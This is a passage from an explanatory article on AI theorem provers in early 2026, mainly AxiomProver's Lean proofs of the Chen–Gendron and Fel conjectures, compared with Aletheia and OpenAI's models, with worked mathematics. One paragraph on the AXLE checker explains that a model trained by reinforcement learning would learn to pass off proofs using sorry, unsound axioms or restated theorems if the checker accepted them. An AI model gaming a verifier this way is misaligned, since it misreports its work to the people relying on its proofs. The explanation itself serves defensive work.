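# AxiomProver's four February 2026 results compared with those of Aletheia and OpenAI's models

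## The claims of early 2026 and the terms needed to read them

AxiomProver is an AI system that proves mathematical theorems, built by Axiom Math, a start-up in Palo Alto, California. In the first days of February 2026 the company posted four research papers whose central proofs came from the system. On 4 February WIRED reported that Axiom's AI had solved four previously unsolved problems. Others repeated the report, including Dohler in *AI Math Startup Cracks Four Long-Standing Unsolved Mathematical Problems*. In the same weeks Google DeepMind published the results of its mathematics agent, Aletheia, and OpenAI's models produced proofs for two other collections of research problems.

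Axiom's four papers have little in common as mathematics:

- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one*, prove a conjecture of Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron, which gives a simple rule for whether a certain count of pairs of whole numbers is odd or even. A classification in geometry depended on it.
- Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, prove a formula that Leonid Fel had conjectured for numerical semigroups (roughly, the sets of amounts one can pay exactly with coins of given values).
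- Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Dead ends in square-free digit walks*, work out how rare "dead ends" are: numbers that no perfect square above 1 divides, but that lose this property whichever digit one writes after them.
- Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Almost all primes are partially regular*, show that almost every prime number divides none of the numerators in an initial stretch of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up all over number theory.

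The "long-standing" in Dohler's title overstates the age of the problems. The Chen–Gendron and Fel conjectures both appeared in print in 2022, the dead-ends question comes from a 2024 paper by Steven Miller and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues raise the question about primes in their own introduction.

### The companies and their systems

Carina Hong founded Axiom Math in March 2025 and raised $64 million in seed funding that year, and the number theorist Ken Ono joined as founding mathematician, according to *Axiom Math's AI System Solves Unsolved Problems and Advances Automated Proofs*. By November the company had two lines of work, which Axiom's *Attacking Hard Open Problems* (2025) describes. A discovery team trains specialised models to construct mathematical objects, such as graphs with unusual properties. A prover team works on proofs that a computer can check, and the February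 results come from that work. AxiomProver takes a problem in prose and returns a statement and a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Axiom's *Proof of Concept* (2026), its account of the Fel experiment, counts a proof as a success only once Lean's checker accepts it.

Aletheia works entirely in ordinary mathematical prose. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three parts, all of which use Google's reasoning model Gemini Deep Think. One part writes a solution, another checks it for errors, and a third revises it. These steps repeat until the checker approves the solution or the attempts run out.

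The comparison includes two OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 Pro, the company's most capable model in January 2026, produced proofs for some of the Erdős problems, which are questions that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom's website collects them and marks each as open or solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* puts their number at 1,179 and says they range from minor curiosities to central problems of number theory. OpenAI ran the other model, an internal one still in training, on *First Proof* (2026), a test of ten questions from its authors' own research. The authors knew the answers but had kept them encrypted. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* explains that a group of mathematicians set up the test because they distrusted the publicity that contest results were getting.

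### The order of events

These systems first drew attention in contests. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats this as the tipping point, but notes that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. The move to research problems took about half a year. The table also draws on Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, about the main mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. OpenAI's own report on the test is *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

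| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 December 2025 | The Putnam contest ends. AxiomProver has solved 8 of the 12 problems and solves the other 4 in the following days | Axiom Math |
| 4 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro produces a proof for Erdős problem 728 | The Decoder |
| 3 February | Date on Axiom's papers about Fel's conjecture and about primes | Chen and colleagues on Fel; Chen and colleagues on primes |
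| 4 February | WIRED reports four previously unsolved problems as solved | Dohler |
| 5 February | Axiom publishes its account of the Fel experiment | Axiom |
| 5 February | The First Proof group releases its ten questions | Silicon Reckoner |
| 10 February | The Aletheia paper appears | Feng and colleagues |
| 13 February | The First Proof group publishes its solutions | Silicon Reckoner |
| 14 February | OpenAI shares attempts at all ten First Proof questions | OpenAI |
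| 20 February | OpenAI rates at least five attempts as probably correct and gives up on a sixth | OpenAI |

At the Putnam, AxiomProver already wrote its proofs in Lean, as it would in February. The twelve proofs range from 340 to 2,054 lines and took between 43 and 518 minutes each. The slowest, for problem A5, took longer than the six hours students get for the whole exam and came in after the deadline. AxiomProver eventually solved 12 of 12 problems, but its contest result was 8 of 12.

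The January work on Erdős problems involved a second AI system, Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to write Lean proofs. For problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument and Aristotle produced a Lean proof, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) then rewrote in readable prose. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some initial feedback. More solutions followed, and Dataconomy counted 15 problems that had moved from open to solved since December, with AI models credited in 11 of them. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdos problem* cites a database of AI attempts in which only one or two in a hundred succeed, mostly on the easier problems.

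AI has since solved far harder problems. The Washington Post reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in May 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes OpenAI's solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

### Lean proofs and proofs in prose

In Lean, people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in such a form that a computer can check every step. A very small example:

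```lean
import Mathlib

theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The second line of text names the theorem and states formally that for every natural number n, the number n + n is even. The last line is the proof. It uses the definition of `Even` from Mathlib, the community library of mathematics already written in Lean, where a number a is even if some number r satisfies a = r + r. The proof must therefore supply an r and a reason why n + n equals r + r. The angle brackets contain these two things. The first is n itself, and the second is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves the equation because both sides are then the same.

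The kernel is the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects a proof. Everything around it can be unreliable without harming the result, because the kernel checks every step of the finished proof. An AI system may therefore guess, and may discard a thousand wrong proofs before it finds a right one.

A writer of Lean can also put the word `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and lets later theorems use the unproved one, which is useful for planning a long argument. Because a file can therefore compile without proving its main theorem, a serious claim has to be "sorry-free". Lean can also list the axioms on which a theorem rests. An ordinary Mathlib proof needs at most three standard ones, and a `sorry` anywhere underneath shows up in the list as an extra axiom. Chen and colleagues report that the Lean theorem in the Chen–Gendron paper is sorry-free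 and depends only on the three standard axioms.

Mathlib limits what a prover can reasonably attempt, because someone has to build any concept the library lacks first. Axiom picked Fel's conjecture partly because it expected that a proof would not need a full theory of numerical semigroups in Lean. It concluded afterwards that the quality and breadth of the shared library are more often the bottleneck than the AI.

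What the kernel cannot do is tell whether the formal statement matches what people had in mind. It will accept a proof of this:

```lean
theorem three_minus_five : (3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

Subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero by design, since −2 is not a natural number. But a reader who took the minus sign in its everyday sense would think that Lean had certified a falsehood. The central formula in the Chen–Gendron paper contains a difference, so the Lean version converts to integers before subtracting to avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues print the formal statement and explain such points of notation so that readers can compare it with the prose. This comparison is especially important with AxiomProver, because the system writes the formal statement as well as the proof.

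A natural-language proof, by contrast, is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. It leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and it explains why the argument works, which Lean code rarely does. Experts or language models must read it to check that it is correct. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case where the prose and formal proofs differed. ChatGPT had drafted a proof in prose, and Aristotle had produced a complete Lean version. The argument needed a map that was an injection, meaning that it never sent two different inputs to the same output. Only after the Lean version was complete did the mathematicians notice that the map in ChatGPT's draft was not an injection. This confused them because the kernel had already accepted the formal proof. Nobody knew exactly which proof it had checked until they translated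 the Lean code back into prose and found a different map that did work. The final paper uses that map.

*LeanMarathon* (2026), which is about turning prose proofs into Lean automatically, quotes a figure from DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems, where only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". A sorry-free Lean proof closes only part of that gap, although the paper says it closes all of it. The kernel would reject every faulty argument among the 200, but it would accept a valid proof of a misread question if the formal statement contained the same misreading.

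### What to ask of each result

Feng and colleagues observe that only a few experts can judge the novelty and significance of most research results, and that misinformation about AI mathematics has spread in the popular media as a result. When reading a claim about AI mathematics, it helps to ask what the system proved, whether the problem was open, who checked the proof and how, and what work people did.

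In this comparison, an open problem is a precise mathematical question with no known published answer. On the Erdős website, "open" means little more than that somebody has searched for a solution and found none. OpenAI researchers had earlier announced that a GPT model had "found" the solution to an Erdős problem, but according to The Decoder, the model had found it by searching the literature. After Axiom's dead-ends paper went up, Chen and colleagues learned that Leon Mirsky had obtained the same result in 1947. The Lean proof is still correct, because Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, not whether its result is new.

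The label "Lean-verified" may cover only part of a proof. In the Chen–Gendron paper, Lean checked one identity, and the rest of the proof is in prose. "Expert-reviewed" means that human readers checked the proof, as they did for Aletheia and OpenAI, and those readers can change their minds. OpenAI at first thought its attempt at the second First Proof question was likely to be correct, but withdrew that judgement after the official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians.

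Autonomy means how much of the work, from choosing the problem to writing the paper, was done without people. The companies' phrases cover different parts of this work. Axiom claims "zero human involvement" for Fel's conjecture, meaning that nobody gave hints, added lemmas or repaired the Lean code once the system had started. People chose the conjecture and wrote out its definitions beforehand, and wrote the paper afterwards. OpenAI reports "limited human supervision", in which staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. People also wrote the final versions of Aletheia's papers, even when the agent had produced all the mathematics, because Feng and colleagues hold that only a person can take responsibility for a paper's contents.

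## AxiomProver's procedure and its proof of the Chen–Gendron conjecture

Axiom followed nearly the same procedure for all four papers. Its staff gave AxiomProver a problem statement in ordinary mathematical prose, a one-line file naming the version of Lean to use (4.26.0 each time), and in most cases a short task file. AxiomProver then worked without further instructions and returned two files: `problem.lean`, which contains the formal statement of the problem, and `solution.lean`, which contains the complete formal proof. People then wrote the paper without using AI.

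The instructions themselves were very short:

| Problem | File with the mathematics | Task file | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fel's conjecture | `Fel_Conjecture.tex` | "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." | Chen and colleagues on Fel |
| Dead ends | `dead-ends.tex` | "Read dead-ends.tex." | Chen and colleagues on dead ends |
| Partially regular primes | `problem.tex` | None listed | Chen and colleagues on primes |
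| Chen–Gendron conjecture (Lean run) | The task file itself | A description of the task in prose | Chen and colleagues on k-differentials |

In the dead-ends problem, the task was to find a formula that the prose statement did not give. AxiomProver had to find it before it could finish the formal statement, so its `problem.lean` contains both the question and the answer.

The statement is in its own file, `problem.lean`, so readers can compare it with the prose version without reading the whole proof. Software can check whether `solution.lean` proves that statement and not an easier one.

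Axiom has kept to this procedure since, with small changes. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), from April, explains that AxiomProver also accepts problems already in formal language, in which case it does not need to write `problem.lean`. By July a single task file was enough. The file for *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) contained the statements of all three main theorems, without solutions. The same paper warns that AxiomProver's proofs may not, at first glance, resemble those in the text. In May, Ken Ono said that the system had in some cases taken roughly 24 hours to go from an open problem to a verified proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Axiom also told Axios that five journals had accepted papers built on its proofs.

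### What Axiom has disclosed about the system

Axiom Math has published little about how AxiomProver gets from a problem to a proof. It calls the system an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover", which suggests that several AI agents, running on more than one model, work on each problem. It also lists how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) each of the twelve Putnam proofs took, and most took between 2 and 21 million. Problem B4 took 249,000 and problem A1 took 7 million, although AxiomProver spent about as long on each. Axiom does not explain the difference, so the token counts are a poor guide to how hard a problem was for the system.

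Axiom has been more open about its checking software, AXLE (the Axiom Lean Engine). Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) report that AXLE had served millions of requests inside the company before its public release in March, both in training Axiom's models and in solving open conjectures, including Fel's. *AXLE* (2026) describes how such a checker is used in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and a score rewards the good ones. A typical training step samples thousands of candidate proofs, and the checker's verdict on each is its score. If the checker accepted proofs that contained `sorry`, used unsound axioms, or replaced the original theorem with a restated one, the model would learn to produce them.

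ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* gives a fuller but second-hand description, which appears to summarise a talk or interview. According to ZenML, Axiom starts from existing models, preferably open-source ones that can handle both code and ordinary language. It trains them further on Lean, partly by reinforcement learning, and has a very large database of Lean proofs, many of them synthetic. To prove a theorem, the system splits the goal into smaller goals, splits those again, and backtracks when an approach fails. The resulting trees have grown from 40 nodes to 4,000. ZenML names differential geometry as a field where gaps in Mathlib limit the system.

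These details are plausible, but Axiom has not set them out in a technical paper of its own. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) promised a technical report on 8 January, and none seems to have appeared since. Axiom has not publicly named the underlying models, explained how the agents divide the work, or said how many open problems AxiomProver tried and failed to solve before February. Without the number of failures, nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate from the four papers.

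### k-differentials and spin parity

The Chen–Gendron conjecture is a statement about counting whole numbers, but it arose in geometry. A Riemann surface is a surface on which one can do calculus with complex numbers. Its genus is its number of holes, so a sphere has genus zero and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, has genus one. A differential on a Riemann surface is an expression that one can integrate along a curve, and near each point it has the form f(z) dz. A k-differential has the form f(z) (dz)ᵏ.

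For example, z²(z − 1)⁴(dz)⁵ is a 5-differential on the sphere. It has a zero of order 2 at z = 0, a zero of order 4 at z = 1, and a pole of order 16 at infinity, meaning that it blows up there. If poles count as negative, the orders of a k-differential on a surface of genus g always add up to k(2g − 2), which is −10 here.

All the k-differentials with the same genus and the same orders form a space called a stratum. Some strata consist of several separate pieces, with no continuous deformation between them. In *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*, Chen and Gendron (2021) set out to describe these pieces for general k. Earlier work had dealt with k = 1 and part of the case k = 2.

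Spin parity is one way to tell pieces apart. It can be computed for an ordinary differential (k = 1) whose zeros and poles all have even order. Consider the functions on the surface that have poles only at the differential's zeros, each of at most half that zero's order, and that vanish at each of the differential's poles to at least half that pole's order. These functions form a vector space, and the differential's parity is odd or even according to whether the dimension of this space is odd or even. Deforming the differential may change the dimension but not its parity, so two differentials with different parities must lie in different pieces.

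For larger k, one first has to take a k-th root of the k-differential. Writing z²(z − 1)⁴(dz)⁵ as the fifth power of an ordinary differential requires a fifth root of z²(z − 1)⁴, but at most points there are five, with no consistent way to choose one. One therefore builds a second surface above the first, with a separate point for each value of the root. On this surface, called the canonical cover, the root is an ordinary differential. If the root's zeros and poles have even order, Chen and Gendron define the parity of the k-differential as the parity of the root. The parity is hard to compute even on a sphere because the cover is usually more complicated than the original surface. In this example, the cover has genus two.

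Mathematicians already knew the pieces of each stratum in genus zero and one. Every stratum on the sphere is a single piece, and Corentin Boissy had classified the pieces on the torus. Chen and Gendron still needed a formula for the parity of each piece when k is odd. They found one but could prove it only by assuming their counting conjecture. The theorems that rely on this assumption are in an appendix to their 2021 paper. The main theorems, which cover surfaces of higher genus among other things, have complete proofs, so it is slightly misleading to say that the whole classification depended on the conjecture.

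To turn the geometry into a counting problem, they start with k-differentials on the sphere that have three zeros or poles, of orders 2m₁, 2m₂ and 2m₃. If k divides m₁, m₂ or m₃, the parity is even. If none of them shares a factor with k, the vector space has a basis of functions whose zeros and poles all lie above those three points. Each basis function corresponds to a triple of non-negative integers that add up to (k − 3)/2 and satisfy one further condition, so the dimension of the space is the number of such triples. A change of variables turns these triples into the pairs in the conjecture.

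Chen and Gendron could extend the three-point case to any number of points by induction, splitting one zero into two, which changes the parity in a controlled way. On the torus they start from two points and proceed similarly. The formula for every stratum therefore depended on the count for the smallest strata.

### The counting conjecture

Let k be an odd number, and let n be a number such that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. Nₖ(n) is the number of pairs of whole numbers (b₁, b₂) that meet these conditions:

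- Neither b₁ nor b₂ is larger than (k − 1)/2.
- Their sum is at least (k + 1)/2.
- b₂ and n·b₁ leave the same remainder on division by k.

The first two conditions together imply that both numbers are positive. The conjecture is that **Nₖ(n) and ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ are either both odd or both even**, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number.

When k = 5 and n = 2, b₁ and b₂ must each be 1 or 2, and their sum must be at least 3. If b₁ = 1, then 2·1 = 2, so b₂ = 2, and the pair (1, 2) counts because its sum is 3. If b₁ = 2, then b₂ would have to leave remainder 4, which neither 1 nor 2 does. Therefore N₅(2) = 1, and ⌊6/4⌋ = 1 too, so both are odd. Geometrically, this single pair is why z²(z − 1)⁴(dz)⁵ has odd parity.

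For k = 11 and n = 2, the numbers run from 1 to 5 and the sum must be at least 6. Doubling 1 gives the pair (1, 2), whose sum is too small. Doubling 2 gives (2, 4), whose sum is 6. Doubling 3, 4 or 5 gives a number above 5. So N₁₁(2) = 1, while ⌊12/4⌋ = 3. The conjecture requires only that these two values have the same parity, and both are odd.

Chen and Gendron checked every odd k up to 21. For k = 19, the count is 1, 3 or 5, depending on n, and the formula gives 5. The surprising part of the conjecture is that the count's parity stays the same as n changes. They also proved the case n = 1 for every k. In that case b₂ must equal b₁, so the proof only requires counting the whole numbers between (k + 1)/4 and (k − 1)/2. They had no proof for general n and presented the question as "an amusing conjecture in number theory".

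According to WIRED, Dawei Chen later spent hours trying unsuccessfully to get a proof from ChatGPT. In January 2026 he described the problem to Ono at a mathematics conference, and the next morning Ono returned with a proof from AxiomProver. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) notes that Ono had taken leave from the University of Virginia to work at Axiom and has shares in the company. Chen then wrote the paper with mathematicians at Axiom.

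### The proof

The proof replaces the count of pairs by a difference between two sums whose parity is easier to find. For a whole number a, take each b from 1 to (k − 1)/2, round ab/k to the nearest whole number, and add up the results. Call the total Fₖ(a). There are never ties, because k is odd. Since rounding x to the nearest whole number gives ⌊2x⌋ − ⌊x⌋, one can also write Fₖ(a) with floors:

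Fₖ(a) = the sum of ⌊2ab/k⌋ − ⌊ab/k⌋ over b = 1, 2, …, (k − 1)/2

The central identity is

Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n).

It holds because of how nb/k and (n + 1)b/k round for each value of b. Let qk be the multiple of k closest to nb, and let r = nb − qk, which lies between −(k − 1)/2 and (k − 1)/2. Then nb/k rounds to q. Since (n + 1)b = qk + r + b, the fraction (n + 1)b/k rounds to q + 1 if r + b ≥ (k + 1)/2, and to q otherwise. That inequality is the condition for (b, r) to be one of the pairs in the conjecture, so each pair adds 1 to the difference between the sums, and every other b adds 0.

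The case k = 11, n = 2 shows this at work:

| b | 2b/11 | Rounded | 3b/11 | Rounded | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.09 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | F₁₁(2) = 3 | | F₁₁(3) = 4 | N₁₁(2) = 1 |

The only row with a difference is b = 2, which belongs to the pair (2, 4).

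The proof uses nineteenth-century number theory for the remaining step, finding the parity of Fₖ(a). For an odd k that shares no factor with a, the Jacobi symbol (a/k) is either 1 or −1. If k is prime, the symbol is 1 when some perfect square leaves the same remainder as a when divided by k, and −1 when none does. Otherwise, it is the product of the symbols for k's prime factors.

Two classical lemmas connect this symbol with counting. In the Gauss–Schering lemma, μ is the number of remainders larger than k/2 when a, 2a, 3a and so on up to a(k − 1)/2 are divided by k. The symbol (a/k) is 1 if μ is even and −1 if μ is odd. By Eisenstein's lemma, (a/k) is also 1 if the sum of all the ⌊2ab/k⌋ is even, and −1 if it is odd. So this sum, which is the first half of Fₖ(a), has the same parity as μ.

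The second half is the sum of all the ⌊ab/k⌋. To find its parity, one divides each ab by k and replaces the remainder r by k − r whenever r is larger than k/2. Because a shares no factor with k, the resulting numbers are 1, 2, …, (k − 1)/2 in some order, and their sum is S = (k² − 1)/8. Since k is odd, each of the μ replacements changes the parity of a remainder. Adding all the divisions modulo 2 then shows that the sum of the ⌊ab/k⌋ has the same parity as (a − 1)S + μ.

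Subtracting the second half from the first removes μ, and Fₖ(a) has the parity of (a − 1)S. So Fₖ(a) is even when a is odd, and has the parity of S when a is even. Since one of n and n + 1 is odd and the other is even, Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n) always has the parity of S. This is why the parity in the conjecture does not depend on n.

The last step is to compare the parities of S = (k² − 1)/8 and ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. Both numbers are even when k mod 8 is 1 or 7 and odd when it is 3 or 5, which proves the conjecture.

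For k = 5 and n = 2, b takes the values 1 and 2. The fractions 3/5 and 6/5 both round to 1, so F₅(3) = 2. The fractions 2/5 and 4/5 round to 0 and 1, so F₅(2) = 1. The difference is 1, as in the direct count. The parities are also as expected, since F₅(3) is even and F₅(2) is odd, like S = 3.

Once Fₖ has been thought of, the rest of the proof is short and uses tools known since the nineteenth century. The hard part was seeing that an unfamiliar count of pairs was a difference of two such sums.

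### Which part Lean checked

AxiomProver worked on the problem in two runs. In the discovery run, it received only the conjecture and returned the reformulation in terms of Jacobi symbols. In the Lean run, it received a task file about the counting identity Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n) (Lemma 2.5 in the paper) and produced `problem.lean` and `solution.lean` for that lemma. The repository also contains a Python script that checks small cases, but Chen and colleagues note that AxiomProver neither wrote nor used it.

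One can state the identity in Lean in a few lines. The version below is a simplified one, not the text of Axiom's file:

```lean
import Mathlib

def N (k n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2) ×ˢ Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2)).filter
    fun b => (k + 1) / 2 ≤ b.1 + b.2 ∧ b.2 % k = n * b.1 % k).card

def F (k a : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ∑ b ∈ Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2), (2 * a * b + k) / (2 * k)

theorem counting_identity (k n : ℕ) (hk : Odd k) :
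    (N k n : ℤ) = F k (n + 1) - F k n := by
  sorry
```

The first definition takes all pairs of numbers from 1 to (k − 1)/2 and counts those that meet the conditions on the sum and on the remainders. The second adds up the rounded values of ab/k. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so the code adds a half before it divides. The theorem states the identity, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The statement contains neither Jacobi symbols nor ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. A Lean proof of this theorem establishes an identity about counting and rounding, but not yet the conjecture.

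The July 2026 revision of the paper explains this division. Axiom left the reduction from the conjecture to the identity, Lemma 2.4, in prose because it depends on Eisenstein's lemma and the Gauss–Schering lemma. Both are well established, but formalizing them in Lean would have taken extra work, and Axiom wanted to test whether the system could discover new proofs, not build a library. That is a reasonable choice for an experiment, but it means that Axios' general description of AxiomProver as a tool that produces full machine-checkable proofs does not fit this paper.

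The gap casts little doubt on the conjecture, because the unformalized argument about parity is a few paragraphs long and a number theorist can check it by hand in an afternoon. The unformalized geometry matters more. Lean checked nothing about Riemann surfaces, canonical covers or strata, so readers still have to trust the arguments Chen and Gendron published earlier to accept the theorem in the paper's title, which gives the parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one.

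The revision also reports a check with AXLE, which Axiom opened to the public in March, a month after the paper first appeared. AXLE confirmed that `solution.lean` proves the statement in `problem.lean` rather than an easier theorem.

AxiomProver did improve on its instructions in one respect, by proving the identity without an assumption included in the task file. The assumption, which comes from the conjecture, is that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. In the Lean proof, AxiomProver put an underscore before the assumption's name to mark it as unused. The rounding argument above doesn't use it either. The conjecture itself does need the assumption. For k = 3 and n = 2, n + 1 is divisible by k and there are no pairs, so N₃(2) = 0. The identity holds because F₃(3) and F₃(2) are both 1, but the conjectured rule would fail because ⌊4/4⌋ = 1 is odd.

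As with Fel's conjecture, Axiom states that nobody helped AxiomProver while it was producing the two Lean files. But the task file for that run already contained the identity that the whole proof depends on. AxiomProver had produced the identity itself in an earlier discovery run, and people then chose it as the part to formalize.

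## The proof of Fel's conjecture

Fel's conjecture relates the numbers missing from a numerical semigroup to the degrees of certain algebraic relations between its generators. Lean checked the whole theorem, not just one identity inside it, and AxiomProver needed only the self-contained statement that Chen and colleagues supplied.

### Semigroups, gaps and syzygies

A numerical semigroup is a set of non-negative integers that contains 0, contains the sum of any two of its members, and leaves out only finitely many non-negative integers. Mathematicians usually describe it by its generators, members that produce every other nonzero member when added together, with repeats allowed. For example, the generators 3 and 5 give the semigroup {0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, …}. The missing numbers, 1, 2, 4 and 7, are called its gaps.

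The Hilbert series has one term for each member of the semigroup, so here it begins H(z) = 1 + z³ + z⁵ + z⁶ + z⁸ + …. It always equals a polynomial Q(z), the Hilbert numerator, divided by a product with one factor 1 − zᵈ for each generator d. For 3 and 5,

H(z) = (1 − z¹⁵) / ((1 − z³)(1 − z⁵)).

Without the numerator, the fraction would expand into one term for every way of making an amount from 3s and 5s. The amount 15 would appear twice, because five 3s and three 5s both make 15, and some larger amounts would be repeated for the same reason. The numerator, 1 − z¹⁵, removes the repetitions.

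In algebra, the coincidence at 15 becomes the relation x⁵ = y³, where x has degree 3 and y has degree 5. Relations like this are called syzygies. Semigroups with more generators have several of them, and further syzygies relate these relations to each other. For example, the generators 4, 5 and 6 have the numerator 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²². The exponents 10 and 12 come from 5 + 5 = 4 + 6 and 4 + 4 + 4 = 6 + 6, and 22 is the degree of a relation between those two relations. The signs in Q alternate from one level of syzygies to the next.

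Leonid Fel studied the sums Cₙ of the n-th powers of these degrees, taken with alternating signs. For the generators 4, 5 and 6, Cₙ is 10ⁿ + 12ⁿ − 22ⁿ, which is 0 for n = 1 and −240 for n = 2. The second value is −2 times the product of the generators. Fel had already proved in general that, for m generators with product π, Cₙ is 0 for n from 1 to m − 2, and Cₘ₋₁ = (−1)ᵐ(m − 1)!π. The gaps affect Cₙ only from n = m onwards.

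### The formula

Fel (2020), in *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies*, took up these higher powers. The paper splits off a known factor and calls what remains Kₚ:

Cₘ₊ₚ = (−1)ᵐ · π · (m + p)!/p! · Kₚ

Kₚ depends on the generators and on the gap sums Gᵣ, where Gᵣ is the sum of the r-th powers of the gaps. Fel worked out K₀ to K₃ step by step, used the software Mathematica for K₄ to K₆, and met "enormous technical difficulties" beyond that. But the same polynomials kept reappearing in the seven formulas, which suggested a general one:

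**Kₚ = the sum of (p choose r) · Tₚ₋ᵣ(σ) · Gᵣ over r = 0, 1, …, p, plus 2ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1) · Tₚ₊₁(δ)**

Here σₖ is the sum of the k-th powers of the generators, and δₖ = (σₖ − 1)/2ᵏ. The Tₙ are fixed polynomials, starting with T₀ = 1, T₁(σ) = σ₁/2 and T₂(σ) = (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12. Tₙ(δ) is Tₙ(σ) with each σₖ replaced by δₖ.

Suppose each generator d contributes an independent random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and d. The polynomial Tₙ(σ) is then the average value of the n-th power of their sum. For the generators 3 and 5, the average sum is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, which matches T₁(σ) = 8/2 = 4.

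The semigroup of 3 and 5 has only one syzygy, of degree 15, so Cₙ = 15ⁿ. Solving for Kₚ gives 15ᵖ⁺¹/((p + 1)(p + 2)), so K₀ = 15/2 = 7.5 and K₁ = 225/6 = 37.5. For Fel's formula one needs the gap sums G₀ = 4 and G₁ = 14, along with σ₁ = 8, δ₁ = 3.5 and δ₂ = 8.25. Then

- K₀ = G₀ + δ₁ = 4 + 3.5 = 7.5
- K₁ = G₁ + T₁(σ)G₀ + 2T₂(δ) = 14 + 16 + 7.5 = 37.5

and both values agree.

In the 2020 paper, Fel assumed the formula, which no one had yet proved, to work out how many of a semigroup's gap sums are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation connects them. Fel also noted that the formula would make every Kₚ positive.

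### The proof

Fel repeatedly differentiates an equation for Q(z) and then sets z = 1. This is awkward because the third derivative of zˢ at z = 1 is s(s − 1)(s − 2), not s³. Summed over the gaps, this gives G₃ − 3G₂ + 2G₁. Fel then has to separate such combinations into power sums, and the expressions grow with every step.

The proof replaces z by eᵗ. Since eˢᵗ = 1 + st + s²t²/2! + …, the powers of s now appear directly, one in each coefficient. A series that holds a sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … in the form a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²/2! + … is called an exponential generating function. Chen and colleagues write every ingredient of the conjecture in this form:

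| Sequence | Its series | First terms for 3 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap sums Gₙ | Φ(eᵗ), where Φ(z) is the sum of zᵍ over all gaps g | 4 + 14t + 35t² + … |
| Tₙ(σ) | A(t), the product of (eᵈᵗ − 1)/(dt) over all generators d | 1 + 4t + (113/12)t² + … |
| 2ⁿTₙ(δ) | B(t) = A(t) · t/(eᵗ − 1) | 1 + 3.5t + 7.5t² + … |
| Syzygy sums Cₙ | 1 − Q(eᵗ) | 1 + 15t + 112.5t² + … |

B(t) has this form because subtracting 1 from every σₖ has the same effect as dividing A(t) by the factor that a generator equal to 1 would contribute.

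The argument starts from the fact that every non-negative integer is either in the semigroup or a gap. Therefore H(z) + Φ(z) = 1 + z + z² + … = 1/(1 − z). Let P(z) be the product of all the factors 1 − zᵈ, so that H = Q/P. Multiplying by P(z) and rearranging gives

1 − Q(z) = 1 − P(z)/(1 − z) + P(z)Φ(z).

Both sides are polynomials, so one can safely put z = eᵗ. Each factor 1 − eᵈᵗ of P is −dt times the matching factor of A, so P(eᵗ) = (−1)ᵐπtᵐA(t). Dividing this by 1 − eᵗ gives −(−1)ᵐπtᵐ⁻¹B(t). The equation becomes

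1 − Q(eᵗ) = 1 + (−1)ᵐπ · [tᵐ⁻¹B(t) + tᵐA(t)Φ(eᵗ)].

It remains to compare the coefficients of tᵐ⁺ᵖ. On the left, the coefficient is Cₘ₊ₚ/(m + p)!, which equals (−1)ᵐπKₚ/p! by the definition of Kₚ. After cancelling (−1)ᵐπ and multiplying by p!, one finds that

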